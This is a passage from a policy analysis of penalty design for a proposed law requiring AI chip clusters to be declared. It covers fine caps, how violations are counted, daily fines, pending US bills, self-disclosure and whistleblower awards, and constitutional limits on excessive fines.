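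Defenders of turnover caps can reply that no regulator would impose $3 billion for three servers. The record supports them, since the EU's fines for bad information have mostly been too small. The law also requires proportionality, which limits what an authority can impose under a high cap. But this defence makes the penalty depend on officials' judgement, and a firm deciding whether to hide a cluster will look at past fines rather than the cap.

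A legislature could fix the low-turnover cases by setting several caps and applying the highest. The EU does something like this for insider trading, where the maximum fine that national authorities can impose on a company must be at least €15 million, 15% of its turnover or three times its profit from the offence. For chips, the cap might be 3% of group turnover or twice the value of the undeclared hardware, whichever is greater. The example firm's cap would stay at $3 billion, while a laboratory with the same cluster and no sales would face a cap of $1.25 billion instead of €15 million.

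The law could also set a minimum fine for deliberately omitting a whole cluster, such as the full value of its hardware, to stop officials from settling for a token sum. A laboratory that could not pay would still own the chips, and the authority could take them.

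## Daily fines and the counting of violations

A statutory cap limits the fine for one violation, so the total also depends on what the law counts as a violation. For the example firm, changing that unit would make far more difference than doubling the cap. With a cap of $10,000, its maximum fine could be $10,000 if the whole omission is one violation, $50,000 if each of the five missed filings is, $4 million if each of the 400 days is, or $200 million if each of the 20,000 chips is.

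### Bittner's bank accounts

Americans who hold more than $10,000 in foreign bank accounts must report them to the government every year. Alexandru Bittner, a dual citizen who ran businesses in Romania, did not know this and filed nothing on time for 2007 to 2011. The government accepted that the failure was not wilful, which capped the penalty at $10,000 per violation. It counted a separate violation for each account in each year, 272 in total, and demanded $2.72 million. Bittner argued that each late annual report was one violation, so the penalty for all five could not exceed $50,000.

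In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a non-wilful failure to file a required report on foreign accounts is one violation, however many accounts the report should have listed. Bittner had held as much as $16 million across more than 50 accounts. The majority reasoned that the law created a duty to file reports, and that the section imposing this duty never mentioned accounts. Congress had set penalties by account for some wilful violations, so it evidently knew how to do this. The government's own letters and instructions had also told the public that failing to file could bring a penalty of up to $10,000. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the most natural reading was that each unreported account was a separate violation.

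If a compute law capped the fine for failing to file "a declaration" at $10,000, the example firm would be in Bittner's position, with five missing reports and a maximum fine of $50,000. The government warned in Bittner's case that the Treasury could avoid a per-report count by requiring a separate form for each account. The majority did not think this settled the statute's meaning, but it is a practical problem for a compute law, because an agency that designed the declaration form could multiply the maximum fine by a hundred by requiring one form per cluster.

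The choice of unit can affect prison terms too. In a part of the opinion that only Justice Jackson joined, Justice Gorsuch pointed out that someone who wilfully failed to report Bittner's 272 accounts would face up to 1,360 years in prison if each account counted as a separate crime, compared with 25 years if each of the five reports did. If each of 20,000 chips counted as a separate crime with a one-year maximum, an executive could face 20,000 years. A legislature that wants to fine companies by the chip should therefore define the criminal offence separately.

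### One large cluster or a hundred small ones

Suppose a second company hides as many chips as the example firm for the same 400 days, but in 100 clusters of 200 chips each. Both companies should have filed one report every 90 days covering all their clusters. The table shows the maximum fines at $10,000 per violation. The last column gives the cap per violation that would produce a $2 billion fine for the single cluster, enough to deter a company that would gain $200 million by hiding it and has a 0.1 probability of being caught.

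| What counts as one violation | One cluster of 20,000 chips | 100 clusters of 200 chips | Cap needed for a $2 billion fine on the single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole omission | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| Each missed report | $50,000 | $50,000 | $400 million |
| Each cluster | $10,000 | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Each day | $4 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Each cluster on each day | $4 million | $400 million | $5 million |
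| Each chip | $200 million | $200 million | $100,000 |
| Each chip on each day | $80 billion | $80 billion | $250 |

If violations are counted by cluster, a company that splits its computing power across a hundred clusters is penalised a hundred times as heavily as a company with the same computing power in one cluster. The U.S. Supreme Court majority saw a similar oddity in counting violations by account. Someone who failed to report a single account holding $10 million would owe up to $10,000, while someone who failed to report a dozen accounts holding $10,001 in total would owe up to $120,000.

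Small clusters are harder to spot, which might justify a somewhat higher fine, but nothing suggests it should be 100 times higher. Counting by cluster would also give companies a reason to link their hidden halls. The second company could cut its maximum fine from $1 million to $10,000 by networking all its chips into one cluster, which would also make them more useful for training a large model.

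Counting violations by report or by day has the opposite fault, because a company that has left one cluster out of a report can leave out another 99 without raising its maximum fine.

If each undeclared chip counts as a violation, the fine rises with the number of chips hidden and stays the same however the company arranges them. The law would need to count H100-equivalents, or a company could lower its fine by buying fewer but more powerful chips. The authority would also have to prove how many chips there were, which is hard if the company has kept no records.

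Another model is the bank-reporting law, under which the maximum penalty for wilfully failing to report an account is $100,000 or half the balance, whichever is greater. Half the value of the example firm's chips is about $312 million. If that were the cap for each missed filing, the maximum for the firm's five missed filings would be about $1.56 billion, enough to deter a $200 million gain if the detection probability were above 13%. However, the bank rule uses the balance on the day of the violation, so someone who empties a $1 million account before the filing deadline faces a maximum of only $100,000. A compute law could close this loophole by using the largest number of chips the company held at any time since its last filing was due.

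### A million dollars a day

Under daily accrual, the penalty grows each day a breach continues. At d dollars a day, the fine for a breach lasting T days is dT. To deter a company that would gain g dollars from the breach and has a probability p of being detected and fined, d must exceed g/(pT). If the company would gain $200 million over 400 days and p is 0.1, the daily fine must exceed $5 million.

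In October 2026, Eugene Vindman, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, which includes daily fines. The bill would make the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centres. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that operators would have to disclose who owned a site, how much energy and water it used, whether supplying it could raise other customers' bills, and any non-disclosure agreements between its owners and public officials. According to Vindman's press release, a company could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for filing an incomplete or misleading report.

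At that rate, the example firm would owe up to $400 million for one undeclared cluster, more than 8,000 times the maximum under the chemical weapons rules. That would deter the firm from leaving a cluster undeclared to gain $200 million if it put the chance of paying above 50%, but not to gain $2 billion. The bill covers electricity, water and effects on neighbours, so a company could comply with it fully without declaring how many AI chips a building held.

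When a company misses several filings, a daily fine can be counted in more than one way. By day 400, the example firm's first declaration is 400 days overdue, and its four updates are 310, 220, 130 and 40 days overdue. If each missed filing were fined separately, the firm would owe for 1,100 days, or $1.1 billion at $1 million a day. If each calendar day counted only once, it would owe $400 million. A statute that said only "$1 million per day of violation" could lead to years of litigation over the $700 million difference.

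Daily fines suit a cluster that earns money for as long as it stays hidden, because the penalty grows with the gain. Suppose the firm gains $500,000 a day and has a 10% chance each year of being found and penalised. If the authority can fine it for the previous five years, the firm has about a 41% chance of having to pay each day's fine. The daily rate would then have to be above $1.22 million for the expected fine to exceed the gain from another day of concealment. Vindman's $1 million would be slightly too low. The rate would have to be higher still if the firm dismantled the cluster after 400 days, because later discovery would be less likely.

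### When the clock starts and stops

Under the simplest rule, daily fines begin the day after a missed deadline. Some bills before Congress would give companies more time. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models at least 21 days before release. The fine for failing to would be at least $100,000 a day, but the Attorney General would first have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

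A notice requirement makes sense for a model on public sale, because the government can easily see it. It would work poorly for a hidden cluster, because the authority cannot send a notice about a site it does not know exists. The example firm could wait until inspectors found its chips, declare them within a week and owe nothing for the previous 400 days. Fines that start only with an official order, like the European Union's periodic payments, have the same weakness.

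A House bill on the environmental effects of AI would give late operators even longer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask a late operator to correct the problem, and could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after its due date. The bill sets no amount but bases the penalty on the facility's size and the length of the delay. If a compute law charged $1 million a day and started counting days only after such a grace period, the example firm's maximum penalty would fall from $400 million to about $218 million.

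It is harder to decide whether the fine should accrue before the company knows about the omission. The arguments are the same as those over strict liability, but daily accrual can make the penalty much larger. A university that overlooked 17 H100s for 400 days would owe up to $400 million at Vindman's rate.

Two daily rates would be a reasonable compromise. Another of Warner's bills, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, sets a maximum of $50,000 a day for negligent reporting failures and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. If the example firm's management learned of the missing cluster on day 100 and still didn't report it, the maximum would be $5 million for the first 100 days and $30 million for the other 300. These rates are far too low for a firm of that size, but a compute law could use the same structure with higher rates. The lower rate should start at the deadline if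 a reasonable company would have known about the cluster.

Under a useful exception in the bank-reporting law, a company can avoid a penalty for a non-wilful breach if it had reasonable cause and its eventual report is accurate for every account. A similar rule for chips would excuse an honest operator only once it had declared all its chips.

Daily fines should stop accruing when the operator files a correct declaration. If any filing were enough, the example firm could stop the fines by reporting only 2,000 of its 20,000 chips. Bittner's first set of late reports covered the largest account but left out at least 25 others, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether filing late and then inaccurately was one violation or two. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would make data centres generate their own electricity sets a clear end point, with fines of up to $100,000 a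 day "until the violation is rectified". A compute law should add that fines stop on the date the operator files the correct declaration, since officials might take months to confirm that it is complete.

Dismantling a cluster should not stop the daily fines either. Otherwise, the example firm could finish a secret training run, sell the chips and cap its fine at $400 million while investigators were still looking for evidence. If the duty to declare continued until the firm disclosed that the cluster had existed, another year without a declaration would add $365 million to the maximum fine.

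A cap on the total fine can defeat the purpose of charging it daily. Penalties for exporters who file late can reach their $10,000 limit within ten days, after which further delay adds nothing to the fine. Without a cap, the fine may grow large enough to make a company afraid to come forward, a problem that the rules on self-disclosure have to address.

### What American laws and bills make reportable

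Most current American reporting laws on AI concern models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the law does not require anyone to register a cluster.

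California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The section has no daily fine, so if five missed cluster declarations counted as five violations, the example firm would owe up to $5 million whether it filed a week late or never filed.

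New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A similar rule for compute would bar companies from running undeclared clusters.

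The act's main penalties, for missing documents and unreported incidents, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that an amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million. Five missed filings could cost $13 million on this scale, if a violation can count as a later one before any court has ruled on the first. But the breach that most resembles leaving out a cluster is failing to file the disclosure statement. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts the fine for that at $1,000 a day. Over 400 days that is $400,000, or about two minutes of the example firm's turnover.

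Illinois passed a similar law on models, SB 315, in 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to a developer's training records might come across an undeclared cluster, though the law is not designed for that.

Two proposals from 2024 dealt with hardware more directly. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of very large clusters identify and keep records on customers who rented enough computing power to train a powerful model, but it would not have created a general register of clusters. Operators would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy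 group in Washington, published a model bill that would have made people report purchases, sales and movements of high-performance AI chips to a new federal agency. Such a law could count violations by transaction or even by chip, but Congress never adopted it.

The newer federal bills cover buildings based on their power use. Warner's data-centre bill starts at 25 megawatts (MW) and the House environmental bill at more than 50 MW. The example firm's cluster, at 20 to 32 MW, might fall outside the first bill and would fall outside the second unless it was part of a larger site. As chips become more efficient, a threshold in megawatts will exempt more computing power.

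The table applies each penalty to the example firm, assuming that the law covers its cluster. It counts either each missed filing as one violation or the whole omission as one breach per day.

| Law or bill | What companies must report | Maximum penalty | The example firm's maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incidents for AI models | $1 million per violation | $5 million | In force |
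| New York RAISE Act | Similar documents | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $13 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $400,000 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Ownership, energy and water | $1 million a day | $400 million | Introduced in October |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Energy, water and backup power | $50,000 or $100,000 a day | $20 million or $40 million | Introduced in July |
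| Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act | Energy and water | $20,000 a day for negligence | $8 million | In committee since March |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Environmental effects | No sum set | Unknown | In committee since June |
| California SB 1047 | Cluster operators had to keep customer records | $50,000, then $100,000 per violation | $450,000 | Vetoed in 2024 |

The $20,000 rate comes from LegisLetter's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, a summary of a Senate bill that would adjust the amount for inflation every three years. Without that adjustment, a daily fine would lose value, as the caps in the chemical weapons act did.

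Of the bills with daily fines, only Vindman's could expose the example firm to fines larger than its assumed $200 million gain. Warner's has another weakness, because it lets states choose whether to enforce the reporting rules but, as King & Spalding point out, does not name a federal agency to collect penalties in states that decline. A company could try to avoid penalties by putting its data centre in one of those states.

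All the pending federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Broadband Breakfast expects the new House, where Democrats will have a majority, to seriously consider mandatory reporting. The Senate could still block it.

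## Self-disclosure and whistleblowers

The people who bought, installed and run a hidden cluster's chips know where it is, but inspectors might search for it for years. Random visits would give an authority about a 2% chance of finding a concealed cluster near the declaration threshold, so it would depend heavily on someone reporting the cluster. To encourage such reports, the law can reduce penalties for companies that report themselves and protect or pay employees who report their employer.

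A few people willing to report can make detection much more likely. Suppose 50 people at the example firm know about its cluster, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling the authority. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 39%. If every report led to a penalty, a fine of just over $500 million would deter the firm from hiding the cluster for a $200 million gain. At a detection probability of 10%, the fine would have to be $2 billion. The real effect would be smaller, because colleagues influence each other and a firm that fears leaks will tell fewer people.

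### Why a firm might report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to Becker's model of crime. A firm that breaks the law and stays silent has a probability p of paying a fine F, so silence costs it pF on average. A firm that reports itself pays a smaller but certain charge, r. A risk-neutral firm will report if r is no more than pF. If r equals pF, breaking the law costs the same on average as before, so the same firms are deterred, but the authority no longer has to look for those that have reported themselves.

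If the fine is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, a firm that stays silent faces an expected fine of $200 million. The charge for self-reporting should therefore be just under $200 million. That would still deter a firm that expected to gain $150 million from a hidden cluster. A firm that expected to gain $300 million would hide the cluster anyway, but would then have a reason to report it.

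The saving in detection effort might be modest for a chip register. Suppose ten of 100 operators have hidden clusters, and the authority examines a random 10% of operators at $5 million each. If all ten confess, the authority has only 90 operators left to sample and saves $5 million out of $50 million. The greater benefit, which Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote, is that an early report can limit the harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill. Inspectors can start monitoring a cluster as soon as they know about it.

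The right discount depends on how likely the firm is to be caught.

| Chance of being caught | Average cost of silence with a $2 billion fine | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 million | 98% |
| 10% | $200 million | 90% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 50% |
| 90% | $1.8 billion | 10% |

A single charge for everyone would therefore cause problems. At $200 million, an owner with a 2% chance of being caught would stay silent. An owner with a 50% chance would report, but hiding a cluster and then reporting it would cost $200 million instead of an average of $1 billion, so the owner would have less reason not to hide it in the first place. The example firm might well be like the second owner, so its charge should be closer to $1 billion. A legislature could make the charge rise with the size of the cluster, because large clusters are easier to find.

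The discount should also shrink as evidence against the firm grows. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know little, and a small one once they have a strong case. Otherwise, the example firm could wait until inspectors asked about missing serial numbers and then claim the full discount.

Even a well-designed charge will not get every offender to report itself. Some companies underestimate their chance of being caught, and others don't know that they have broken the law. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small to persuade offenders who had a good chance of escaping.

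### How daily fines discourage confession

Daily fines can make a company less willing to confess the longer it waits. Suppose the example firm owes $1 million for each day its cluster has been undeclared, with no discount for reporting itself. If it stays silent for another year, it has a 10% chance of being caught at the end and paying for every undeclared day. Otherwise, it dismantles the cluster and pays nothing.

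| Day | Cost of reporting now | Average fine after another year of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30 million | $39.5 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $46.5 million |
| 400 | $400 million | $76.5 million |

After about 40 days, staying silent costs a firm less than reporting, so a firm that discovers a forgotten cluster on day 100 would have a reason to hide it. Waiving 90% of the accrued penalty would reduce the cost of reporting on day 400 to $40 million, and each further day of delay would still add $100,000.

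But the firm would also give up whatever the cluster earned. Reporting on day 400 would save it $36.5 million in expected fines, so it would stay silent if another year of concealment was worth more than that. At the $183 million a year assumed earlier, even a complete waiver would not persuade it to report, so the daily fine would have to be higher.

A company needs time to count its chips before it can file a correct declaration. Export-control law lets companies send a short notification of a significant violation first and a full account later. A compute law could do the same, and stop the daily fine on the day the company sends the notification, provided it files the full declaration by a fixed deadline.

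### Environmental audits and cartels

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that disclose their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If it found the violation some other way, that part can still be cut by 75%. The agency may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

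On these terms, the example firm would hand over its $200 million gain and pay nothing more. If it had a 5% chance of being caught and fined $2 billion, silence would cost it $100 million on average, so it would keep quiet. The offer appeals mainly to companies that gained little. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found roughly this pattern in 2004. The violations that companies disclosed tended to be less serious than those the agency found, and more often concerned reporting and record-keeping. A similar policy for chips would probably bring in more forgotten clusters than deliberately hidden ones.

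Self-disclosure could improve companies' behaviour. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

Competition authorities offer more to companies that confess to fixing prices. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically given immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to report the cartel before an investigation begins, and to its employees if they cooperate. Applications had averaged about one a year before the change and became far more frequent after it. In 2016, the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for taking part in a cartel. MAN, another member, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

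The economist Nathan Miller found that the number of cartels discovered in the United States rose after the 1993 change to leniency policy and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones.

Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first and get the immunity. A firm that hides a cluster alone doesn't face this pressure. A compute law could create it by offering immunity to the company that leases the firm its building, or to employees who helped hide the cluster. Angelucci and Han, who model corporate crime, note that leniency programs for companies often protect the employees involved as well, but that programs for employees to report are rare.

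### Exyte's disclosure

In September 2024, BIS divided self-disclosures of export-control violations into two tracks. A company can describe minor or technical violations briefly and combine up to three months' worth in one submission. BIS generally closes these cases within 60 days, either with no action or with a warning letter. Violations with an aggravating factor require a full account and an investigation. For a chip register, the faster track would suit errors such as a wrong serial number, but not the omission of a whole cluster.

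In serious cases, disclosure halves the maximum base penalty. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a 50% discount makes disclosure worthwhile only if the company thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being caught. If BIS's extra penalty for deliberate silence raised the fine by half, a 33% chance would be enough.

A settlement with Exyte, a German company, shows how limited the credit for self-disclosure can be. In 2021 and 2022, one of its Chinese subsidiaries helped deliver 884 items, such as flowmeters, to the Beijing operation of SMIC, a chipmaker on the Entity List. According to Troutman, an American law firm, the subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that deliveries within China needed a licence. Exyte investigated and reported the matter itself, but BIS still fined it $1.5 million on transactions worth about $2.8 million.

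Exyte's fine after disclosure was 54% of the value of the goods. If BIS would otherwise have fined it twice their value, about $5.6 million, disclosure saved money on average only if the chance of being caught was above 27%. That threshold rises to 54% if the fine would have equaled the goods' value. Local deliveries through Chinese distributors are hard for an American agency to detect, so a company concerned only with money might have kept quiet.

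Troutman notes that nearly all earlier disclosures ended with no action or a warning letter, and that the exceptions tend to involve national-security priorities. For example, GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over $17.1 million of semiconductor wafers sent to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million over $6.67 million of goods sent to Russia. A large undeclared AI cluster would also be a national-security priority, so the example firm's lawyers would give these cases more weight than the average one. They would have little else to guide them, since BIS removed its fixed discount ranges in 2024. A compute law should publish its self-report charge in advance so that firms can compare it with the risk of staying silent.

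### An amnesty when the register opens

Most owners would need no amnesty when a register opens, because the duty to declare would be new and they could comply by the first deadline. But owners who had bought smuggled chips could expose themselves to punishment for breaking export controls by declaring them. Their chips would also be among the hardest to trace through sales records. A one-time amnesty could waive penalties for buying smuggled chips if the owner declared them and accepted monitoring. It could also give owners who missed the first deadline a few more months.

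The closest precedent is the US Internal Revenue Service's programme for undeclared foreign bank accounts. Between 2009 and 2018, people could generally avoid prosecution by declaring their accounts and paying the tax they owed, interest and a penalty. More than 56,000 people did so and paid $11.1 billion. The main penalty rose from 20% of the highest balance in 2009 to 27.5% in 2012, which gave people a reason not to wait. The risk of being caught had also increased shortly before the programme opened, because the Swiss bank UBS agreed in February 2009 to give the US government the names of some customers.

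Ordinary tax amnesties have a weaker record. The economists James Alm and William Beck found in 1993 that a Colorado amnesty had no lasting effect on tax collections. In an earlier laboratory experiment with Michael McKee, they found that compliance fell after an amnesty but rose if stricter enforcement followed it. After one amnesty, people may put off complying because they expect another.

A chip amnesty would therefore work best if the authority had the sellers' records and the power to inspect sites before it made the offer. The government would also have to persuade owners that there would be no second amnesty. Some would object that the amnesty rewarded smugglers' customers, but the alternative might be to leave those customers' chips unmonitored. The government could still prosecute the smugglers.

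### Awards for whistleblowers

American authorities learned much of what they knew about UBS from Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker there. Birkenfeld went to prison for helping a client evade tax, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) awarded him $104 million. In large cases the IRS pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects, and it has paid them more than $1 billion since 2007.

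The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. *Issue Brief*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the programme helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Some of those cases would probably have succeeded without a whistleblower, so the figure overstates what the awards achieved.

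A newer programme run by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes office, also pays 10% to 30%. It covers money laundering and sanctions, but breaches of the Commerce Department's export controls do not fit cleanly within it, according to whistleblower.law, a law firm's site.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a whistleblower award programme at BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Under the House version, as described in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of a collected fine above $1 million, and non-US citizens would be eligible. The act concerns illegal exports, so it could help expose smuggled chips but would not cover a failure to declare legally purchased ones.

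The table applies the same award rule to the example firm.

| Penalty rule | The example firm's maximum fine | Award at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical weapons rules | $48,120 | None |
| Fixed sum under export-control law | $1.9 million | $190,000 to $570,000 |
| $1 million a day | $400 million | $40 million to $120 million |
| 3% of turnover | $3 billion | $300 million to $900 million |

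A low cap on fines therefore also makes whistleblowing less attractive. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An award of $570,000 would not compensate an engineer who risked losing that much. The largest awards in the table are far more than anyone would need, and a legislature could reasonably cap them.

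Daily fines could also encourage employees to delay reporting. An employee entitled to 20% of a fine that grew by $1 million a day could gain $200,000 by waiting a day. Paying only the first person to report would make waiting risky if several people knew about the cluster. The SEC can reduce its whistleblower awards for unreasonable delay in reporting.

### Protection in AI law

The United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protection for private employees generally depends on the type of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Warnings about AI often fall outside both federal and state protections, because many of the dangers don't involve breaking the law.

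California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

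An engineer who reported an undeclared cluster would struggle to meet California's test if the chips were running an ordinary commercial service. A compute law would make failing to declare a cluster illegal, so many state whistleblower laws would cover the report. The law should still include its own whistleblower protection, so that employees don't have to work out which state's law applies.

Congress was considering broader protection in 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical provisions, covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections in the draft Great American AI Act. The draft's sponsors later introduced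 one part of it as a bill. The Washington Examiner's article on that bill, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, mentions audits and transparency reports but no protection for whistleblowers.

These proposals cover contractors and require only a reasonable belief, and both details would be especially useful for chips. Contractors often install the power, cooling and network equipment, so a law that covered only employees would leave out many of the people who had seen a cluster. The reasonable-belief standard would help because an electrician can see that a hall is full of AI chips but usually can't check whether the owner has declared them.

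The MIRI draft goes further than any of these bills. Article X protects people who give credible information in good faith about concealed chips, undeclared data centres or false declarations. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families. States would have to prevent retaliation, provide confidential channels and offer asylum. Any non-disclosure agreement that restricted a protected report would be void. National law would still have to set the penalty for an employer that retaliated.

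The draft provides for "incentives" but sets no award. Scher and colleagues write that governments could pay whistleblowers, but that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". That concern is serious when an official reports a secret government project to a foreign power, but it hardly applies when an engineer reports a private company to their own government.

### False reports, secrets and internal compliance

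Awards may attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Reports about chips should be easier to check than most allegations of fraud, because the authority can compare an address with its register and electricity records before sending inspectors. Since awards come only from collected fines, reporting an invented cluster would earn nothing. A competitor might still make a false report to cause a disruptive inspection, so the law should penalise deliberate lies but not honest mistakes.

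A whistleblower could also reveal trade secrets or help a foreign government steal an AI model. The authority needs to know where the chips are, how many there are and who operates them, none of which requires a copy of the model. The law could protect disclosures of those facts to the authority while leaving the company free to sue an employee who gave its code to a competitor. Officials would need to keep the reports confidential, as they do with declarations of chemical plants.

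Companies object that awards encourage employees to bypass internal compliance departments. If an employee tells the company first, it can correct an honest mistake and declare the cluster itself. The SEC accommodates employees who report internally first. If they contact the agency within 120 days, it treats their tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report when deciding awards. Employees can also go directly to the SEC, which matters if the compliance department reports to the executive who hid the chips.

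Under a matching rule for companies that the Justice Department adopted in 2024, a company that receives an internal report and discloses the matter within 120 days can still qualify for the department's most lenient treatment, even if the whistleblower has already gone to the government. For chips, a shorter deadline would make sense, because 120 days would span a whole quarterly filing period. The example firm could count its chips at a reported site within a few weeks, and it would have a strong reason to hurry if every employee who knew about them could claim an award.

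## Legal limits on fines and on how they are imposed

A $2 billion fine for five missing filings would almost certainly end up in court. The example firm could challenge both the size of the fine and the procedure used to impose it. Each argument that courts accept makes the firm less likely to have to pay.

### Bajakajian's suitcases

In June 1994, customs inspectors at Los Angeles airport found about $230,000 in the checked bags of Hosep Bajakajian, who was flying abroad with his family. Travellers may take any amount of cash out of the United States, but they must report sums above $10,000. When an inspector explained this, Bajakajian admitted to having $15,000, although the family had $357,144. He pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to report the money, and a federal statute required the court to confiscate all of it.

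In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that confiscating all of the $357,144 a traveler had failed to declare when leaving the country would violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. A confiscation counts as a fine if it is a punishment, and it is then unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of a defendant's offense". The majority chose this test over strict proportionality because legislatures should normally decide punishments and judges cannot measure the gravity of a crime precisely.

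Confiscating all the cash failed even the lenient test. Bajakajian's crime was "solely a reporting offense", and he was taking lawful money abroad to repay a lawful debt. Under the sentencing guidelines, he faced at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. If he had escaped notice, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country. The majority also rejected the idea that the harm was proportional to the sum, since Bajakajian had not done anywhere near 30 times as much harm as a drug dealer who fails to report $12,000.

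The example firm could make a similar argument, since it bought its chips legally and could have kept them if it had filed. Confiscating the $625 million cluster would take all of the undeclared property, as in Bajakajian's case.

The government's best reply is that the missing information matters far more for compute than it did for Bajakajian's cash. Reporting the money would not have stopped him from taking it out of the country, whereas a firm that hides a cluster avoids the monitoring that enforces limits on training. The majority also stressed that Bajakajian was not a money launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the people the law was mainly meant to catch. A compute law would mainly target firms that train banned models on hidden chips, so a court might accept confiscation from such a firm. It might reject confiscation from a firm that used its hidden chips to serve ordinary customers,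 because that firm would be closer to Bajakajian.

A legislature can make a large fine easier to defend in court when it drafts the law. Judges look at the other penalties for the same offence, so if a compute law paired a $2 billion fine with the one-year maximum prison term found in the chemical weapons rules, they would have reason to think lawmakers did not consider the offence very serious. It would also help to explain in the statute why the fine has to be a multiple of the gain. The majority in Bajakajian did not discuss the chance of detection, and without an explanation a fine of ten times the gain may look vindictive.

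### Fines on bank accounts and companies

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Eighth Amendment limits civil penalties for failing to report foreign bank accounts. The First Circuit held in 2022 that these penalties are not "fines" in the constitutional sense, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) acknowledged that ruling but took the opposite view in the case of Isac Schwarzbaum, who had not reported accounts in Switzerland and Costa Rica. *11th Circuit Returns FBAR Penalty Case to Trial Court* (Zagaris, 2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit has since sent a $2.3 million penalty back to a trial court for review under the Eighth Amendment.

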